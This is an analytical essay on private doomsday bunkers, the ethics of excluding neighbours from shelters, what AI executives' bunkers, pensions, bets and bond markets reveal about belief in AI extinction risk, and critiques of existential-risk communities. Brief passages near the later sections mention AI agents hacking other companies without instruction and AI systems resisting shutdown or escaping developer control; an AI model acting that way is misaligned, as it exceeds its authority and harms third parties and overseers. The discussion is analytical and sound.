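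These cases show that people who own a refuge can still support prevention, but not whether they would have done more without one. To find that out, someone would have to compare founders' spending and decisions before and after they built their shelters, and no one seems to have done so.

### Neighbours at the door

In July 1961, as the Berlin crisis threatened to become a war, President Kennedy told Americans that shelter could save families outside the blast. Sales of home shelters boomed, and some buyers planned to defend them. Time's *Gun Thy Neighbor?* quoted a Chicago suburbanite who intended to mount a machine gun at the hatch. Charles Davis, a hardware dealer in Texas, said his thick wooden door was there "to keep people out", and he had stored four rifles and a pistol.

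The moral objection is that a shelter has limited room, so its owner can rely on it in an emergency only if he is willing to turn people away, by force if necessary. If it is wrong to send a neighbour back into the fallout, it is also wrong to build a shelter that protects its owner only if he is willing to do that.

Clergymen who spoke to Time disagreed about whether a shelter owner should let others in. Hugh Saussy, an Episcopal priest in Atlanta, said a Christian should give up his place to anyone who wanted it. Earl Kalland, the dean of a Baptist seminary, thought it would be a mistake to let a tramp take the place of one's children. Francis Filas, a Jesuit, thought an owner could bar the door but could use violence only if a break-in would itself ruin the shelter.

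L. C. McHugh, another Jesuit and a former ethics professor, went further than any of them. In "Ethics at the Shelter Doorway", published in the magazine America, McHugh (1961) argued that a family has the first right to the shelter it built. A single man may heroically give up his own place, but a father should think twice before giving away his children's. McHugh called people who try to break in "unjust aggressors" and argued that the owner may use whatever means will stop them. He suggested hiding the entrance and left readers to decide whether to pack a revolver.

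The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of "justifying murder" (Keane, 2023), and the Episcopal bishop of Washington called his position "utterly immoral". The editors of the Christian Century asked who would want to live in the society that such survivors would create (quoted in Futility Closet, *Shelter Morality*, 2019). When officials discussed public shelters with the president, his brother Robert remarked that they could just station Father McHugh at each one with a machine gun.

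McHugh may have written partly to provoke. The magazine guessed in his author's note that he would be the first to give up his own place in a shelter, and a rival publisher thought he was being ironic. But he raised more hard questions about the subject two months later, so he probably meant readers to take the problem seriously.

He reasonably argues that one person too many lowers everyone's chance of survival, but his later claim that crowding the shelter makes sure nobody survives is usually false for fallout. If a shelter has two weeks of water for six people, a seventh cuts the supply to 12 days, when the radiation outside is only about 20 percent stronger than at two weeks. Even with 12 people, the water lasts a week, by which time the radiation has fallen to about 0.2 percent of its level one hour after the explosion. In the earlier example of a house in moderate fallout, someone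 who then spent a whole day outdoors would receive about 5 rads, far too little to make them ill.

Heavier fallout would leave less margin, and a crowded shelter can become dangerously hot and stuffy. Still, an owner who shot a neighbour to save two days of water would do something terrible for very little benefit. McHugh's stronger claim might be true of a filtered tent surrounded by mirror bacteria, where opening the door once could kill everyone inside.

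A defender of private shelters doesn't have to go as far as McHugh. An owner can put his family first and then let in as many others as the shelter will safely hold, which is what most owners told Time they planned to do. Anyone left outside is no worse off than if the owner had never built it. This seems a good answer to the claim that building a shelter is wrong, but it doesn't justify turning people away while there is room. It also leaves the owner with some horrible decisions. Cole, the farm developer, said he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman at the end of his driveway "holding a baby and asking for food".

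Planning ahead can prevent many of these decisions. McHugh told readers who wanted to be heroic to build a shelter for their neighbour. But most people can't afford to build two shelters, and many can't afford even one. John Kenneth Galbraith, then ambassador to India, was furious about a draft government pamphlet that suggested escaping fallout by boat. He called it "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats", since few car workers owned a cabin cruiser. According to the introduction to a 2019 reprint of McHugh's essay, historians say the essay made Kennedy reconsider backyard shelters and direct people to public buildings instead.

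The ecologist Garrett Hardin later applied similar reasoning to whole countries. In *Living on a lifeboat* (1974), he pictured each rich nation as a lifeboat, with some of the world's poor swimming around it and hoping to get in. If the passengers let everyone aboard, the boat sinks. In a popular version of the essay, *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), Hardin argued that a boat with 50 passengers and 60 seats should still admit no one, because the empty seats are a "safety factor" that keeps it afloat in bad conditions.

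Critics have attacked both Hardin's reasoning and his facts. Mandle (2004), in a blog post also titled *Lifeboat Ethics*, points out that Hardin dismisses blame as irrelevant but complains one sentence later that a world food bank would give "slovenly rulers" no reason to save. Science for the People's *Hardin's Lifeboat Adrift* calls his ecological analysis "scientifically wrong". Later evidence also counts against it. The world's population has roughly doubled since Hardin wrote, yet famine kills a much smaller share of people than it did in the twentieth century. Unlike passengers in a lifeboat, countries can grow more food and trade with one another.

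A sealed bunker is more like a lifeboat than a country is, because nobody can enlarge it during the emergency, but its owner chose its size beforehand. In the 1960s American planners allowed 10 square feet per person in public fallout shelters. By that cramped standard, the 5,000 square feet reported for Zuckerberg's shelter could hold 500 people for a short stay, if it had enough air and water. An owner who has spent millions on a cinema and a swimming pool can hardly give lack of space as his reason for turning neighbours away.

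### Which objections apply to an ordinary household

A family with two weeks of food doesn't have to worry about guards turning on it or an air system breaking down. The futility objection applies to the family only if it expects that food to get it through a long collapse.

The exclusion objection also applies to ordinary households, including the Brexit stockpilers who said they would share only with their immediate families. But food and water are much easier to share than a sealed room. A family can give a neighbour a meal without putting itself in danger, and storing a week's water for two neighbours takes only 14 extra gallons.

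One household's emergency kit will hardly affect how much that household does to prevent disasters, but the combined effect across millions of households could matter. Szasz fears that if most voters with money drink bottled water, fewer of them may press for clean tap water. Emergency kits are less worrying because they run out within weeks, leaving their owners as dependent on public services as everyone else.

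Two of the objections are much stronger when the bunker's owner is very rich. A billionaire could help far more people than an ordinary family could, so his failure to help is harder to justify. He also has less excuse for keeping people out, because he can afford to build room for them.

The objection that bunker owners are escaping a danger they helped create applies only to people whose own decisions add to that danger. The concern that a bunker weakens its owner's stake in preventing a disaster is also most serious for these people. Both objections could therefore apply to an AI executive with a modest salary and a well-stocked cellar, but not to a billionaire who made his money selling shoes, even if he owned several bunkers.

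## What a bunker reveals about its owner's beliefs

When the head of an AI company warns that AI might kill everyone and also turns out to own a bunker, people draw three conclusions. Some think he knows about a danger that the public doesn't. Others think the bunker proves that he sincerely expects a disaster, whether or not he is right. A third group thinks it proves that he doesn't believe his own warnings, since a bunker would be almost useless against a misaligned superintelligence. The third conclusion contradicts the first two, because a man who privately thinks AI is harmless neither expects it to cause a disaster nor has secret knowledge that it will.

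The owner's sincerity also doesn't show whether the danger is real. Many people who stocked their cellars for the Y2K bug sincerely feared a collapse that did not come. Conversely, a salesman who thinks burglary is rare may frighten people into buying locks on a street where burglars are at work.

### What each conclusion assumes

All three conclusions rely on revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they do. But a purchase depends on both. Suppose a $10 million bunker would raise its owner's chance of surviving some disaster by 50 percentage points. If he would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, the bunker is worth its price to him if he thinks the disaster has at least a 2 percent chance of happening. If he would pay $10,000, a 0.2 percent chance is enough. If he would also have spent $9 million to use the same rooms as a cinema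 and wine cellar, 0.02 percent is enough. An outsider who knows only the price can't tell which of these probabilities he believes.

Each conclusion therefore needs an extra premise:

| Conclusion | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| He knows something the public does not | He bought the bunker because of information that others lack, and he understood it correctly |
| He sincerely expects a disaster | He would not spend this much on a danger he thought unlikely |
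| He does not believe his warnings about AI | He knows a bunker can't stop AI, and someone who feared AI would not prepare for anything else |

The premise about secret knowledge is plausible only for some people and some dangers. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever knew more than the public about OpenAI's unreleased models, but the founder of a social network has no special knowledge of Russia's nuclear plans. And though Sutskever knew what the models could do, he didn't know how they would affect the world.

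Michael Cohen rejects this inference altogether in *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can’t predict the next global catastrophe* (Pearls and Irritations). He argues that vivid disasters such as nuclear war feel more likely than they are, that people with a lot to lose dwell on losing it, and that a bunker is partly "a psychological comfort object". This is a reasonable warning against treating billionaires as prophets. But his own conclusion, that the bunkers reveal the anxieties of extreme privilege, has the same weakness as the inference he rejects. He gives no evidence that billionaires misjudge rare disasters more than other people do, and a calm person who could easily afford a bunker might buy one too.

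Very rich people can spend millions preparing for a danger they think unlikely, so owning a bunker doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe. Similarly, people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down.

Someone can build a bunker and still believe that AI might kill everyone. If he puts the chance of that at 30 percent, he still has a 70 percent chance of living in a world with blackouts, pandemics and wars, and can sensibly prepare for those. He may also overestimate what a bunker can do. The charge of disbelief would be much stronger against an executive who built a shelter after saying publicly that AI was the only danger worth worrying about and that no shelter could protect anyone from it. None of the founders with documented shelters is known to have made both claims.

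### How much a bunker should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much evidence a bunker provides. Imagine 1,000 founders, of whom 300 fear that AI will cause human extinction. Suppose that 50 percent of the founders who fear it build shelters, and that 40 percent of the others build them too. These figures are invented, but the steps would be the same with real ones:

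1. Of the 300 who fear extinction, 150 build shelters.
2. Of the 700 who don't, 280 build shelters.
3. That makes 430 founders with shelters, of whom 150, or about 35 percent, fear extinction.

So learning that a founder has a shelter should raise an observer's estimate that he fears extinction from 30 percent to only about 35 percent. The size of the increase depends on how much more often founders who fear extinction build shelters than founders who don't, not on how many fearful founders build them. If only 5 percent of founders who don't fear extinction built shelters, the same calculation would give 81 percent.

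A bunker might even be evidence that its owner doesn't fear AI. As with the water tank, a person who expects AI to kill everyone has slightly less reason to buy a bunker. If 36 percent of the fearful founders and 40 percent of the others built shelters, finding a shelter would lower the estimated chance that its owner fears AI from 30 percent to 28 percent. Nobody has counted how many in each group built one, so an observer can't be sure whether a bunker is evidence for or against its owner's sincerity about AI.

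Several things suggest that the two rates are close. A bunker costs a billionaire so little that even a slight worry can justify it. Some buyers like elaborate buildings, or want a room where photographers and kidnappers can't reach them. A foreign estate may help its owner live somewhere with lower taxes. The evidence is also distorted, because owners hide their shelters and their reasons, and journalists probably look hardest for bunkers among people who have already talked about the end of the world.

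A bunker built out of fear of unrest is especially likely to mislead observers about its owner's beliefs. Some of Osnos's interviewees feared a backlash from people who lost their jobs to AI. An executive who builds a shelter for that reason expects his product to succeed, and he may think extinction is a fantasy.

A bunker is weaker evidence of the danger itself than of its owner's belief in it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger from AI is real, and that a founder would have a 48 percent chance of fearing it if it were real and a 28 percent chance if it were not. The overall chance that the founder fears AI is then 30 percent, as before. Learning for certain that the founder fears AI should raise the observer's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 16 percent, but learning only that he has a bunker should raise it to 10.4 percent. Ten more bunkers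 would add less than ten times as much, because founders socialize with and copy one another.

### Pensions, resignations and bets

Better evidence of sincerity comes from actions that someone who didn't hold the belief would have good reason to avoid, and that have few other explanations. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risk from AI, gave an example in October 2026. "I do not save for retirement right now," he told The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). He added that he had a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, from his time at Google, but had not paid into it for a decade.

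It matters more that Soares isn't saving elsewhere than that he stopped paying into the account, since people generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. If he is wrong about AI, not saving will leave him poorer in old age, so someone who was only pretending to be afraid would have good reason to save in secret. Outsiders can't check whether Soares does, but he has also spent 12 years working on the problem, after engineering jobs at Google and Microsoft.

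Not saving for retirement is still compatible with several beliefs. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, reports that Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 percent. At a return of 3 percent above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $24,300 in 30 years. If the saver has a 50 percent chance of being alive to spend it, that is worth about $12,100 on average, still more than $10,000. So a 50 percent chance of extinction makes a pension much less attractive but not absurd. Someone who expected AI to make everybody rich might also stop saving.

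His choice doesn't mean he has given up, either. "I don't think it's inevitable," Soares said, and he told Thompson that he does everything he can to stop it. Wilkins calls his warnings a "schtick" and points out that there is no consensus that such a future is possible. That is a good reason not to adopt Soares's estimate merely because he lives by it, but it has no bearing on whether he believes it. Repeating the statement about his savings in interviews doesn't make it stronger evidence of his belief, since he is describing the same choice each time.

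Resignations can be costly as well. In the warning he published on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." How strongly his departure suggests that he believes his warning depends on what he gave up. An employee who gives up $2 million in shares he has not yet earned provides much stronger evidence than one who already owns his shares and has another job waiting.

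Staying at an AI company is harder to interpret. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next decade at more than 10 percent. He could be staying because he thinks he can make the technology safer from inside, but someone who thought the risk was negligible and enjoyed the salary would also stay.

Donations to prevent the danger are useful evidence of belief if they are large for the donor. A billionaire would hardly miss $10 million, and he may get a tax deduction and good publicity for giving it. An engineer who gives away a third of her salary every year is more convincing.

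A bet can show how strongly someone believes the world will end, but that person has to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect winnings afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. For Yudkowsky this amounts to borrowing at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which is a poor deal unless he thinks there is a good chance he will never have to repay. But the sum is so small that he could also have taken the bet just to make a point.

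### Interest rates before an apocalypse

People can make a version of Caplan's bet with much larger sums in the bond market. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon or to wipe out humanity. People who expect to be either very rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

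A rough version of the standard formula is:

Real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + (1 or 2) × expected annual growth

A 1 percent annual chance of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the rate. Share prices are much less useful for this purpose, because extinction would push them down while rapid growth might push them up.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin still thought markets were not expecting it soon. The 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. His benchmark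 for transformative AI is economic growth of around 30 percent a year, which would push rates far higher.

Rates then rose. In August, the American government auctioned 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). If fear of extinction explained the whole increase since March, investors would be expecting an extra extinction risk of about 0.22 percent a year, or 6 percent over 30 years.

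There are more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The American government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion. The companies' heavy borrowing shows that they expect data centres to be profitable, which is compatible with an ordinary technology boom.

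Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the rise in yields. *What is Driving Up Yields?* (Clark Center Forum, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of a panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) looks at early November, when AI shares fell sharply but long-term yields barely moved. If borrowing for AI had been driving yields up, yields should have fallen too. A few weeks earlier, though, the ten-year yield dropped from above 5.3 percent to 5.1 percent during a smaller fall in AI shares. One week of trading is weak evidence either way.

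*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) is a more systematic test, with a puzzling result. It examined American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which online forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In a simple model, the falls imply that the average release either lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

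That extreme outcome could be extinction or its opposite, a world so rich that money hardly matters. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on bond prices, so the prices can't reveal which one investors have in mind. Yields may also have fallen for other reasons. Good news about AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, and Kung and Paron explore this kind of explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

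Some economists question whether transformative AI would raise interest rates at all. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker (2025) points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI is likely to invent a $200,000 treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a person's life, a sensible person might save more to afford it. According to Blockworks, Caleb Maresca predicts in one paper that people will race to invest so that they own part of the AI economy, which pushes rates up. In another, he finds that the interest rate on the safest investments could fall to almost zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

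These objections concern growth more than extinction, but using markets to measure fear of extinction has a separate problem. An investor who thinks the world will end can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree with him while there is still time to spend the money. He might also plan for the futures in which he survives, and save as usual. Bond prices may therefore reflect very little of what the most frightened investors believe.

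Even so, the effect is large enough to make the test useful against high estimates. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years is about 7 percent a year, so if most investors shared Soares's view, the theory implies that ten-year rates should be about seven percentage points higher than otherwise. In mid-October the whole ten-year yield, including compensation for inflation, was 5.1 percent, so investors in general plainly don't agree with him. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent would add only about one point, which the effects of deficits, oil prices and central banks could easily hide.

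None of this shows that Soares or Hubinger is insincere, because the market reflects other people's beliefs. The market is some evidence about whether the danger is real, to the extent that investors have thought about it carefully.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics often explain AI companies' warnings of catastrophe as sales pitches. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A technology that could end humanity sounds important enough to deserve enormous investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Customers may also infer that an AI capable of wiping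 out civilisation can handle routine tasks such as email. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that the warnings help impress investors and the press.

A related charge is that the companies want regulation that suits them. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow could close a start-up but would only be a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue. Politicians may also let the companies that frightened them write the rules.

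"Marketing" can mean that the speakers are lying, or only that their employers benefit from what they say. Most of these critics mean the second, and a warning that benefits a company can still be sincere and true. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

There is good evidence against the stronger charge of lying. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about extinction, years before it had a chatbot to sell. Soares, who works at a nonprofit that sells no AI, gives similar warnings and wants the companies to stop. It is also not obvious that fear helps sales. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular, and customers who believe a product might kill their children may vote to ban it. Brooks links the fall in AI shares in November to investors' worries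 about tighter regulation and limits on data centres, so a company that asks for tough rules is asking for something its investors seem to dislike.

Support for limits on AI is better evidence of a person's beliefs if the limits would hurt that person. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and his company, xAI, released its first model that November. The pause never happened, so he lost very little by signing. The executives who asked for limits on the whole field in 2026 risked more, because their companies had much more to lose. But a limit that binds every competitor hurts each company less than stopping alone would, and a company that is ahead might like a rule that keeps its rivals from catching up.

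The details of a proposal reveal more about a company's beliefs than its general support for regulation does. According to TechSpot, Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a high threshold would spare most small developers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups, but it would also leave most of Anthropic's own business unaffected. The proposal is therefore consistent with both a sincere fear of catastrophe and a wish for rules that seldom apply. To distinguish these motives, an observer would need to see whether Anthropic still supports the rule when it blocks one of the company's own models shortly before release.

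Incentives can also shape sincere beliefs. An executive who would lose a fortune by stopping has a strong motive to believe that less careful rivals would take his place, and after saying so for a few years he may believe it completely. This helps explain how people can keep building something they think might kill everyone. It also means that even proof of an executive's sincerity wouldn't show that his judgement is sound.

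Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and military AI. That could be true even if every warning were honest and accurate, because attention is limited. The objection concerns what politicians and journalists should discuss first, not how likely extinction is.

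Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that researchers who fear a misaligned AI mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a cause of that behaviour. If he is right, the fear is mistaken no matter who profits from it. But a chess program can beat its opponent without wanting anything, so the lack of inner goals doesn't by itself make an AI safe. The risk depends on whether a capable system could keep acting in ways that people can't correct.

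An observer can investigate the danger from AI without guessing at anyone's motives. TechSpot mentions many incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies without being told to. Marx thinks such stories are good publicity for the industry, but the hacked companies have their own records of the incidents and no reason to help sell AI. Those records are better evidence about the danger than a blast door in Hawaii, though the incidents were a long way from extinction.

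## How critics connect bunkers to the existential-risk communities

Some critics treat founders' bunkers as evidence about a whole intellectual community. Effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists share donors, and often ideas and friends, with the technology industry. If some of those donors expect to escape a disaster, the critics suspect that the community ranks disasters in a way that suits people who can escape.

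### Why a rich donor might play down climate change

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a well-known version of this argument in a 2021 Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn had said climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself uncontrollably.

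Torres considers two explanations, and bunkers appear only in the one Torres finds less convincing. The first is that Tallinn had a fortune of about $900 million, and very rich people can avoid much of the harm from a hotter climate. Torres mentions Peter Thiel's property in New Zealand, Richard Branson's hurricane-proof island and Reid Hoffman's guess about "apocalypse insurance". Torres writes, "That's one possibility, for sure," but then proposes a "deeper reason", longtermism.

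The bunker explanation has some logic. Someone who can buy his way out of floods and heatwaves, but not out of an AI catastrophe, has a selfish reason to worry more about AI, as Tallinn does. But by the same logic, such a person should care little about pandemics, which a well-stocked house can keep out, and preventing pandemics has long been a favourite cause of donors in this community. Torres also doesn't say that Tallinn has a refuge of his own, and all of Torres's examples are other people.

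Torres's preferred explanation is about the very large number of people who might live in the future. Torres describes a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of extreme poverty and helping 0.00000000001 percent of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. That percentage is 10 billion people, so Torres thinks a longtermist has to choose them. Torres also quotes a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, if 100 trillion people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) is worth as much as saving a million lives.

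Compared with such numbers, a climate disaster that killed billions would matter little as long as civilisation recovered. Torres thinks rich people like longtermism because it gives them a reason not to worry much about poverty or climate change, and even to believe they are better people for worrying about something else.

One reply is that neither explanation of Tallinn's remark is necessary. By Bostrom's definition, a disaster from which humanity recovers is not an existential risk, however many people it kills, and Torres accepts that runaway warming is unlikely. Anyone who accepts both points will reach Tallinn's conclusion, whether they are rich or poor. They could still spend everything they have on fighting climate change while denying that it is an existential risk.

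Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the real dispute is about facts, and that longtermism could make climate change more important. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000. If 100 trillion people are yet to live, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, more than 12 times the number of people alive today. Longtermists who use these figures give AI priority because Ord thinks an AI catastrophe is 100 times as likely, not because they think climate change is trivial.

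That works for the small chance that warming ruins humanity's future, but not for the harm that warming will almost certainly do. Suppose a heatwave kills 100,000 people and has no effect on later centuries. By Greaves and MacAskill's sums, preventing it is worth a tenth as much as cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, a change far too small to measure. Brennan answers that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people, partly because the cheapest opportunities in any one cause run out. This defends the funders' practice well but strong longtermism less well, since a funder who followed the sums alone would stop helping present people whenever a slightly better way to reduce extinction risk turned up.

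Longtermists also complain, with some justification, about selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom's statement that the top four priorities should all be preventing existential catastrophe, but omits its opening words, which limit the claim to "standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, which suggests that people should perhaps simply regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad".

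Haydn Belfield defends longtermism but accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom. His *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a reply to an earlier work by Torres, argues that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres notes that another defender, Avital Balwit, worked at the institute Bostrom ran and was therefore defending her boss. This connection is a reason to check her claims, but anyone can settle a dispute about a quotation by reading the original.

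### Seven ideas under one label

Torres later widened the charge with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. According to DAIR's page *TESCREAL*, the pair coined that word in 2023 for a "bundle" of seven movements. Three are the rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism. The other four are transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people; extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space; and singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

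Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of the twentieth-century eugenics movement and kept many of its prejudices. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps AI developers avoid accountability. They would rather researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test properly.

Brennan thinks the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley seldom state, such as the belief that AI will largely determine humanity's future. People can share such assumptions and still disagree about most things, as Republicans and Democrats do while taking elections for granted. But Torres often writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, to whom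 Torres and Gebru apply the same label, thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. Since the label covers both men, we can't use it to predict what someone thinks about AI policy, let alone whether they own a bunker.

Similarly, the argument about eugenics may explain why certain ideas appeal to certain people, but an engineer with no interest in eugenics can still worry about an AI that resists being switched off.

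### The Nauru memo

One document does combine effective altruism, genetic enhancement and a bunker. In July 2023, the bankruptcy estate of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed a complaint in a Delaware court to recover money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and three other former executives. *Sam Bankman-Fried's brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island* (Schwartz, 2023) describes what the complaint contained.

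The complaint describes a memo "exchanged between Gabriel Bankman-Fried and an officer of the FTX Foundation", the company's charity. Gabriel, the founder's brother, ran a group that campaigned for protection against pandemics. The memo discussed buying the tiny Pacific island state of Nauru and building a bunker there to "ensure that most EAs [effective altruists] survive" an event in which "50%-99.99% of people die". It also proposed "sensible regulation around human genetic enhancement" and a laboratory for it, and stated that there were probably other useful things to do with a sovereign country.

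Gabriel Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Michael Tremonte, said his client had no part in any plan to buy Nauru. He said Gabriel had received a link to the memo by email but had not written, requested or forwarded it. Schwartz adds that prosecutors had not accused Gabriel of any wrongdoing in FTX's collapse. The Block's *Bankman-Fried using company funds for criminal defense, FTX says* presents the quoted words as Gabriel's writing, but the complaint says only that two people exchanged the memo, not which of them wrote it.

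If the quotations are accurate, someone at the foundation or close to it took the idea seriously enough to write it down, and someone thought it worth sending to the founder's brother. Critics can fairly question the judgement of at least one person with access to a very rich charity. But the quotations don't show that the foundation approved the plan, set aside money for it or approached Nauru's government. The estate also had a reason to choose embarrassing passages, because it was arguing that the charity did little except improve its founders' reputations. Some other projects in the complaint did receive money, including $400,000 for animated videos about effective altruism.

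The memo is much weaker evidence about effective altruists in general. Most of them had no say in what the foundation's staff wrote, and nobody had asked whether they wanted places in a bunker. To show that the movement's members hope to save themselves, a critic would need a survey of them or evidence that several of its organisations had funded such shelters.

Even so, the plan's stated aim is to shelter most members of one movement, which makes it more like a large private bunker than a refuge for humanity. If 99.99 percent of people died, about 800,000 would still be alive, and if half died, 4 billion would be. Humanity could probably survive without the effective altruists on Nauru. Saving them in particular makes sense only as a favour to friends, or if the writer believed they would guide the recovery better than other survivors.

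Nauru was also an odd choice, since it imports most of its food. The quoted passages don't say what would happen to the roughly 12,000 people who already live there.

### A small field with few funders

The sociological criticism is stronger than the argument from any one memo, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns a bunker. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest total wellbeing, so it counts creating more happy people as a benefit. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men.

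Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group that has the power to make decisions and that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. They think the field of existential risk fits this definition because it is concentrated in a few elite universities and has wealthy donors, who often hold advisory positions. The field also influences governments. For example, a report by the UN secretary-general has mentioned existential risk, and Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work when he was Britain's prime minister.

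Cremer and Kemp's chapter is mainly a critique of the field's best-known texts, supported by other people's surveys. They did not ask working researchers what they believe, so they can show that the leading texts depend on unusual values, but not how many people in the field share them. A 2007 survey of transhumanists is weak evidence of what someone who now designs better respirators believes. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular moral view might be correct, but they object to relying on a single view when philosophers disagree so much and everyone would have to live with the result.

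The two researchers have said that writing the critique cost them friends and collaborators. They say senior scholars warned privately that criticizing leading figures might put funding at risk, though the pair did not know whether that fear was justified. MacAskill responded publicly by offering to help fund critical work. Torres similarly says that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. Outsiders can't easily check the critics' accounts, but the fear of losing funding can be enough to keep researchers quiet, even if donors never punish anyone.

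Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes close ties among AI safety funders, researchers and companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the transition to very powerful AI. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at the AI companies. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, founded the organisation from which the evaluator METR emerged and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer reports that people generally seem to handle such conflicts of interest in good faith but can still mistake groupthink for truth.

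Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so at least one publication has criticised the ecosystem that its own funder supports.

Defenders of the field reply that an argument isn't wrong because of who funded it. If Tallinn pays a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system, the flaw is still real. This is right about any one finding, but money can still distort the overall picture. Suppose ten equally careful researchers study whether an AI could escape its developers' control, and five conclude that it could. If donors renew only those five researchers' grants, researchers who warn of danger will write most of the later papers on the subject. Even if every paper is sound, readers will get a false impression of how evenly researchers had been divided.

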